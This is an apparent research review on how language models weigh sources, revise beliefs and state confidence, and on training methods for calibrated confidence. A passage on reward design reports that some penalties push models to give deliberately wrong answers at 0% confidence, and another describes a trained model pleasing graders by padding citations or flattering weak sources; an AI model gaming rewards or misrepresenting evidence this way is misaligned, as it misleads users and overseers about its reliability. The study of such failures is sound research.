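A model can recognise the better source without relying on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models fictional scenarios in which two sources made conflicting claims. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate requests, the models named the source with the better record and chose which claim to support. The researchers then swapped the two records. With nothing else to distinguish the sources, a model that relies on the records should reverse its choice.

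| Model | Named the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

If Qwen3.8-27B had reported which source was better, it would have been right, but its choice ignored that difference. This is a serious problem for a paired statement, because a model that writes that its likelihood "already allows for" a weak source may be right that the source is weak but wrong that the likelihood allows for it.

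Some models could be prompted to use the record. In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 1 point when the records were swapped. Restating the facts about the sources at the end of the prompt raised this to 26 points, and adding a table and a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The table alone made almost no difference. The same rule did not change how a smaller Qwen model responded to the records.

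Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. It also found that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

### Retrieved text that doesn't answer the question

Retrieved pages can be reliable and relevant without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) called a text sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

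Models of that time could judge quite well whether a text was sufficient when asked directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. But when models answered questions, they declined less often if they were given any retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is reasonable because the text often helped, but when the text was insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining. Tahermazandarani and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, report overconfidence in more recent models when clinical information is missing.

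The models in Joren and colleagues' study correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which the text they were given was insufficient, often from what they had learned in training. The researchers therefore combined a separate model's label of whether the text was sufficient with the answering model's own probability of being correct. For some models and question sets, this predicted errors better than the probability alone. At certain settings, it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than five percentage points. As when analysts' confidence labels predict accuracy, the improvement suggests that the likelihoods didn't fully reflect the missing evidence, which is also a reason to report sufficiency separately.

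### When a document contradicts the model

A model may also read something that conflicts with what it learned in training. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probability that 12 models assigned to various answers, then showed them an answer from an outside source such as a calculator. In one example, the calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127.

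By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its original odds by the strength of the new evidence. Kawada and Kellis found that models first shrink their original odds by raising them to a power below 1. On arithmetic problems, the power was between 0.20 and 0.65, when it should have been 1. Suppose a model thinks 127 is nine times as probable as 137, and a calculator's report favours 137 by 4 to 1. The correct odds are then 9/4, which gives 127 a 69% chance. With a power of 0.4, the odds become 9^0.4/4, or about 0.6, and the chance falls to 38%, so the model would switch to the wrong answer, 137.

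As with the better source, the models assessed the evidence correctly but did not base their answers on that assessment. On a set of logic problems, they rejected a wrong proposed answer when asked only to check it, but used it 93–100% of the time when asked to solve the problem.

Metales and colleagues' experiment suggests that giving documents less weight wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that resisted every contradiction would reject genuine updates as well as false claims. Three copies of a report raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of false claims about known facts from 6% to 31%, and its acceptance of genuine updates to known facts from 6% to 39%.

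### Changes of mind under challenge

How much a model responds to new information should depend on how good that information is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by asking models to choose between two latitudes for a city. The models then read advice from a fictional AI system, along with that system's stated accuracy. Some prompts showed the model its own first answer and others hid it. The researchers measured likelihood from adjusted token probabilities, so they could compare each revision with the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

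When its first answer was hidden, Google's Gemma 3 12B reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, but to agreement only 1.1 times as strongly. If a model starts at 80% and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the correct likelihood is 63%, a fall of 17 points. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37% and reverse the answer. The model even responded to advice with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss. When such an adviser disagreed and the starting likelihood was 77%, the model changed its answer about half the time, although random variation accounts for some of these changes.

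The model changed its mind 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. With no new information, seeing the answer made it overconfident by 21 points. On an easy task, it usually changed a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it was not simply copying what it saw. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but current models may not have biases of the same size. Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) points to a related bias in models' stated confidence.

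A prediction such as "more evidence could move this estimate by ten points" would therefore also need to specify whether the model can see its earlier answer. The same advice could have a large effect in a new conversation but a small one when that answer is visible. Testing whether a model revises its estimates as much as it says it would requires asking it to predict its own revisions, which Kumaran and colleagues did not do.

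None of these experiments asked a model for both a likelihood and its confidence in the evidence. The table shows the closest equivalents.

| Experiment | Dimension | Closest equivalents to the two statements | How they moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metales and colleagues | Reliability | "True" and "unsure" answers to one question | Together, because choosing one excludes the other |
| Shao and colleagues | Reliability | Likelihood only | Not tested |
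| Zhang and colleagues | Reliability | Choice of claim, and naming the better source | Separately in several models |
| Joren and colleagues | Reliability | The model's probability, and another model's sufficiency label | Separately enough for the label to add information |
| Kawada and Kellis | Reliability | Answer used, and verdict on the proposed answer | Separately |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Responsiveness | Likelihood only | Not tested |

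The experiments also leave out the range of reasonable opinion. Models can assess evidence separately from choosing an answer, but in some cases the two were separate because the models failed to use their assessment when choosing.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's explanation for its stated confidence may be sensible but not the real reason. A model could write "my confidence is low because I found only one source" when the low confidence came from training or from the usual style of such answers. Ulmer and colleagues found that five commercial models' use of uncertain language depended heavily on the subject area and the conversation, neither of which is evidence about the claim.

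Some evidence suggests that stated confidence reflects an internal assessment. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models assess an answer while producing it, before being asked for a rating, and draw on that assessment when they state their confidence. The assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. But it seems to concern how well the answer fits the question, so it supports the stated likelihood more than any explanation of the evidence.

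Other findings show that a model's stated confidence can omit information present in its internal activity. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases in which a simple program reading a model's internal activity could partly separate right from wrong answers, while the model's stated confidence was close to useless for this on the same questions. The paper also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's internal representation of an answer's accuracy is unrelated to its representation of the confidence it will state.

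Kawada and Kellis provide the most direct evidence about explanations. When they altered a model's internal state so that its answer changed, its stated judgment of the evidence could change afterwards to match. Altering the internal signal for whether a proposed answer was valid had almost no effect on a Llama model's final answer, but it did affect a Gemma model's. Whether a stated reason is the real one may therefore depend on the model.

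A separate model could write the description of the evidence, as in Joren and colleagues' study. Nan and colleagues had a second model diagnose the first one's uncertainty. They presented the answers as a fictional person's work because earlier research suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own. A separate model's description may give readers a better account of the sources, but it doesn't show that the first model used them.

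The evidence-changing test can check whether a model's estimate depends on the evidence it cites, without looking inside the model. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance "because of two polls", the tester should remove each poll separately and then both together, since either poll alone could support the same estimate. If the estimate is still 60% without either poll, the polls probably weren't the reason for it.

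## Training a model to state both

Developers can train a model to state better likelihoods because they can check each answer and score the probability the model gave it. Confidence in the evidence is much harder to train because there is no answer key for how strong the evidence behind an estimate was.

### Rewarding a correct answer and an honest probability

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model answers many questions with known solutions, a program gives each response a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so training does not encourage the model to express doubt.

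Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to this reward. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its own uncertainty and a probability q that the answer is correct.
2. A program checks the answer and sets y to 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The reward is y − (q − y)².
4. Training makes the responses with the higher rewards more likely.

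A correct answer stated at 80% earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while a wrong one earns −0.64. If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when the model states the true chance. The first term rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Small changes to this formula can encourage a model to give a deliberately wrong answer with a probability of 0%, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage this. The table gives the expected reward for an honest model in three cases.

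| Reward | Best answer has a 30% chance | Best answer has a 70% chance | Deliberately wrong answer, stated at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |

When the penalty is doubled, failing on purpose earns a model more reward whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. Tan and colleagues trained a small model this way on questions about supplied texts. Its accuracy was 10% on the hardest questions and 53% on the easiest, compared with 21% and 63% when only correctness was rewarded. The doubled penalty made little difference on one collection of mathematics problems, but on another accuracy fell to almost zero. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy collapsed in every case. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with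 a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues used the safe version to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions with paragraphs of text. They had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question, so the model had to learn to lower the probability it stated when evidence was missing. The gap in the table is the average difference between stated probability and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

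| Training | Accuracy on this kind of question | Gap | Accuracy on six other collections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly removed the gap on familiar questions. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty reduced its gap only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the penalty had a gap of just 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. On unfamiliar questions the gap was still large, at 0.21, and the probabilities the model gave to contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

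These experiments used small models, so the results may not carry over to the largest current systems. The models in the 2026 comparison by Tan and colleagues, which included a version of Google's Gemma 4, had at most about four billion parameters.

### ConfTuner and training on a full distribution

Reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach a model which number to write. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), the methods that train confidence alongside reasoning all have the model write a number as text and then score that number, so the model gets feedback only on the number it happened to write.

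*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores every confidence number the model could state, from 0 to 100. After the model has answered, the method calculates the Brier penalty for each number and averages the penalties, weighting each by the model's probability of writing that number. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has an 80% chance of writing "90" and a 20% chance of writing "10". The penalty is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.65. Training then shifts the model towards the lower number. The penalty applies only to the confidence statement, so the model gets no direct reward for deliberately answering wrongly.

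ConfTuner needed only 2,000 questions with one answer each, whereas an earlier method that estimated confidence from repeated answers used nine million answers. Across five sets of questions, it reduced the average gap from 0.28 to 0.11 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. The training also carried over to the labels "high", "medium" and "low", which separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. These labels still indicate the chance that the answer is correct, although they resemble an intelligence agency's confidence levels.

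ConfTuner also removes a signal that developers might have hoped to use, the spread in the numbers a model might write. If a model is equally likely to write "40" or "80", the spread could mean its evidence is weak. ConfTuner's average penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the single number closest to the true chance, so training teaches the model to pick one number however little it knows. Averaging the Brier score over a second-order distribution rewards false certainty for the same reason.

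A third method has the model spread its probability over all the possible answers. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) asked the model for a list of answers whose probabilities add up to 1, with "None of the above" covering anything not listed. Training gave a reward of −1 to lists whose probabilities didn't add up to 1 and used the formula of Damani and colleagues for the rest. Compared with training on a single probability, this reduced the gap for the small model Qwen3-4B from 0.32 to 0.18 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.25 to 0.09 on open-ended ones, with almost no change in accuracy.

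Listing alternatives works better in some subjects than in others. Before training, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution lowered its accuracy on olympiad mathematics from 73% to 67%, perhaps because a chain of calculations normally leads to one answer and leaves no obvious alternatives to list. Training raised accuracy to 74%.

A distribution over answers is still only a set of likelihoods. In an evenly matched election, the forecaster with rigorous polls and the one with no information would both write "50% and 50%", and all three training methods would reward them equally.

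### Evidential deep learning

The most direct way to train the second statement is to have a network output a second-order distribution. In evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kandemir and Kaplan proposed in 2018, the network outputs an amount of "evidence" for each possible answer, and the method treats these amounts as if they were counts of observed cases. If the network outputs 8 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the likelihood of "yes" is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 90% and the standard deviation is 0.09, the same as for someone who started with a uniform prior and saw eight successes in eight trials. If it outputs 0 for both, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

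The network learns to output whatever amounts of evidence reduce its training penalty, and these amounts are not counts of actual cases. Bengs and colleagues showed that such penalties either favor false certainty or let the developer's settings determine the spread of the predicted distribution.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) found that evidential networks can report too much uncertainty or too little. On an artificial task, a network reported high uncertainty in a region where its probabilities were already accurate. On photographs that many people had labelled, the network reported an average variance of 0.053, but the squared error of its probabilities was 0.430, about eight times as large. When the researchers made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each photograph and adding more possible labels, the reported variance fell to 0.031, as if the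 network had more evidence, but the squared error barely changed, at 0.418.

### Predicting pairs of answers

Johnson and colleagues proposed a better target that uses two independent answers to each question. They train the model to predict the first answer, and then to predict the second after seeing the first. They compare this to letting a student look at someone else's exam paper, which doesn't help a student who already knows the subject. Likewise, the more the first answer helps the model predict the second, the less the model knew.

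Take the bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%. A model that can't tell the coins apart gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. If that toss lands heads, the coin is probably one of those that favour heads, so the chance for the second toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. With a bag of fair coins it would stay at 50%. In general,

variance = chance of the answer × (its chance after seeing it once − its chance before).

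For the mixed bag this gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which matches the variance a tester would find from pairs of tosses. Only training requires two answers per question. Afterwards, the model treats its own answer as if an expert had given it, and the developer measures how much this raises the probability of the same answer.

Johnson and colleagues prove that predicting pairs well is equivalent to reporting variance well. If a model's probabilities for pairs are calibrated, then among the cases it can't tell apart, its variance equals the average squared distance between its stated probability and the true one. If the variance is 0.0005, for example, the true probability is within 10 percentage points of the stated one in at least 95% of such cases. The usual penalty for predicting text also works for pairs. Because it is a proper scoring rule, a model can't lower its expected penalty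 by overstating or understating its variance.

The method worked well on the labelled photographs. The best network trained on pairs gave an average variance of 0.054, close to the squared error of 0.052. On the harder version, the average variance was 0.153 and the squared error was 0.150.

A second experiment used a small language model trained on true statements about the digits of pi, such as that a digit is even or that its name has three letters. Each digit has several true statements, so each statement has a low probability even when the model has learned the digit. The model hadn't learned the 2,506th digit, but when asked about it, answered that the digit was six. That sentence became about four times as probable once the model was given it as someone else's answer, which showed that the model was guessing. Rejecting answers whose probability changed a lot in this test left no more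 false statements than other common filters did. The model wasn't perfectly calibrated, though, and after some malformed sentences the probability changed in ways it never would in a calibrated model.

In a third test, a model learned to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, one expert's route would have revealed a lot about where it was safe to walk. The filter therefore rejected the routes across the ice, and the model went around the lake.

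The main obstacle is data, because the method needs independent answers to the same question, as the test for higher-order calibration does. One-off events such as elections don't provide them. If the answers share a source, the model will learn to report too much ignorance. The largest model in these tests had 85 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot. The variance measures how much the model fails to distinguish between cases, so readers can't use it to tell whether a document is unreliable.

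### Predicting how far a search will move the estimate

A model could also learn to predict how much its likelihood estimate will change with new evidence. The developer would collect questions about events that happened after the model's training, along with dated documents. The model would read the documents available on Monday, state a likelihood and predict the squared change in that likelihood by Friday. It would then read Friday's documents and give a new estimate, and the developer would score the prediction against the actual squared change.

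If training adjusts both estimates, the model can get a perfect score by predicting no change and ignoring the new documents. To prevent this, the developer could have a fixed copy of the model make the second estimate without seeing the prediction. The copy would still make mistakes. Kawada and Kellis found that models give their original odds too little weight when new evidence arrives, so a model trained on the copy's revisions would learn to predict larger changes than the evidence justifies.

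Rewarding large changes in the model's estimates would be worse. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes tests in which models read up to 16 pieces of evidence about a scientific hypothesis. On average, every model gave the truth a higher probability by the end. But the model whose estimates changed most, Qwen3 with its reasoning turned off, had the worst Brier score. A developer should therefore score both estimates against the outcome as well.

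Artificial questions can supply exact targets. *Same Answer, Different Future* adds 8, 16 or 32 new tosses to a coin's record. If 12 of 16 new tosses land heads, the rule for a coin of unknown bias says the probability of heads should rise from 50% to 70% when the old record was one head in two tosses, but only to 57% when it was twenty in forty. Training on such questions would be a starting point at best, because a model could learn to count tosses without learning to judge news reports.

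Nobody appears to have trained a language model on its own revisions. The closest work is *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), which gives a model the same question with different amounts of evidence, measures how often it answers correctly with each amount, and trains an estimator to predict that rate before the model answers. Each rate is a likelihood, and the difference between the rates with and without a document shows how much the document helped. If a model is right 40% of the time without a document and 75% with it, fetching the document is probably useful. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) offers some theoretical support for testing the ability to judge how useful new information will be. It shows that contracts based on predictions can separate experts from non-experts when the expertise lies in acquiring information.

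### Predicting disagreement

To train a model to state the range of reasonable opinion, a developer could use disagreement among other forecasters as the target. The developer would give the same documents to a panel of experts or models, collect their probabilities, and train the model to predict the spread. The developer can see the panel's probabilities, so an ordinary squared-error score works.

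Some suitable data on human predictions exist. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) uses 20,426 expert predictions about 1,560 images, about 13 per image, to infer what one expert would say from what another has said. Collecting 13 careful forecasts for each political question would cost far more, so developers would be tempted to use a panel of models instead.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) explains that machine-learning researchers already treat disagreement among trained models as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. In the photograph experiments, however, eight separately trained networks disagreed equally little on the ordinary and the harder photographs (average variance 0.014 on both), while their squared error rose from 0.053 to 0.148. All eight had the same weakness, so their level of disagreement did not reveal it. A model trained to predict that disagreement would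 have learned to be confident on the harder photographs.

A developer can also accidentally make the panel agree, for example by training all its members on one another's answers. Using models from different companies would help, though they would still share many mistakes. Human experts can also rely on the same sources, and they may disagree for political reasons even when the evidence is good. A more accurate label for this target is therefore "how much this panel would disagree", with the panel named.

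### Matching graders who use a rubric

None of these targets directly measures how reliable the sources are. To measure that, a developer could have graders rate the evidence using a checklist like GRADE's, covering whether the sources are independent, whether they address the question, how old they are and whether they conflict. The developer could then train the model to give the same ratings.

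A model trained this way could learn to please the grader, for example by citing ten articles that reprint one report or by describing a weak source in impressive terms. Graders should therefore read the original sources rather than the model's description of them. They should rate the evidence without seeing the stated likelihood, since people who read "95%" may assume the evidence is strong. If two trained graders often disagree about the same evidence, the model has no stable target to learn.

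AI graders would be cheaper, but the model being trained would learn their errors. Li and colleagues criticize an earlier method, LACIE, for this, since it relied on a model's judgment to label responses as confident or unconfident. LACIE dealt with confidence in answers, and no one seems to have published an attempt to train a model on rubric ratings of its evidence.

A developer could rely less on graders by training on the evidence-changing test, for example by adding either a copy of an article or an independent one. The developer knows which change they made, so these comparisons have correct answers. They can teach the model which of two sets of sources is stronger, but not whether a particular set deserves "moderate" or "high" confidence.

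### Three failures to test for

Training can produce statements that sound sensible but carry no information. The easiest way for this to happen is for the model to learn to always say "moderate", a habit that the National Intelligence University's paper describes among analysts. Suppose the training score counts low, moderate and high as 0, 0.5 and 1 and penalises the squared error. If half the cases have weak evidence and half strong, a model that can't tell them apart gets an average penalty of 0.25 by always saying "moderate" and 0.5 by guessing between low and high. To detect this, a tester can build a set of questions whose evidence is known to be weak or strong and check that the model beats a constant answer. In one of ConfTuner's tests of verbal labels, a model's labels separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. It scored exactly 0.5, the same as it would have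 by using one label every time.

An interval can be too wide to be useful. A prediction that a model's estimate on Friday will be between 0 and 100%, for example, is always correct. Manchingal and colleagues found that in their multiple-choice tests, the intervals from their five adapters contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups of answers. Intervals from 0 to 100% would have contained it in all 30, so the count means little unless the widths are also reported.

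A standard score for intervals penalizes both width and misses. For an interval that should contain the later estimate 90% of the time, the penalty is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the estimate falls outside it. Suppose a model gives a range of 50–70% for Friday's estimate. If the estimate falls inside the range, the penalty is 20. If it is 75%, the penalty is 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. With one miss of that size in every ten forecasts, the average penalty is 30, compared with 100 for a model that always gives 0–100%. Because Friday's estimate is a number, this method avoids the problem of scoring a range of probabilities against a single yes-or-no outcome.

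A confidence statement that merely repeats the likelihood is the hardest failure to notice. Some research builds this failure into its definitions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model with a slightly different form of the reward that Damani and colleagues used, then labels its wrong answers "epistemic" errors if the stated confidence was above 0.5 and "aleatoric" errors otherwise. These labels divide errors by likelihood and don't show whether the model lacked knowledge. The paper also uses a better approach, in which a second model sorts the errors by reading the reasoning and is told to ignore the stated confidence. Asking for two numbers doesn't guarantee two kinds of information either. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains models to state confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answer, but it uses both to improve the calibration of the answer.

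A tester can check whether a model separates likelihood from confidence by holding the likelihood fixed. A model shown one head in two tosses, and then twenty in forty, should say 50% both times but report more confidence in the second figure. Another check needs no special data. By Keynes's rule, a claim and its opposite have the same weight, so the model should report the same confidence in the evidence for both. For real forecasts, the tester can compare estimates of about 70% that the model marked "low" confidence with those it marked "high", as an intelligence agency could with its past reports. If further searching moves both groups equally far, the labels don't help predict how much an estimate will change with new evidence.
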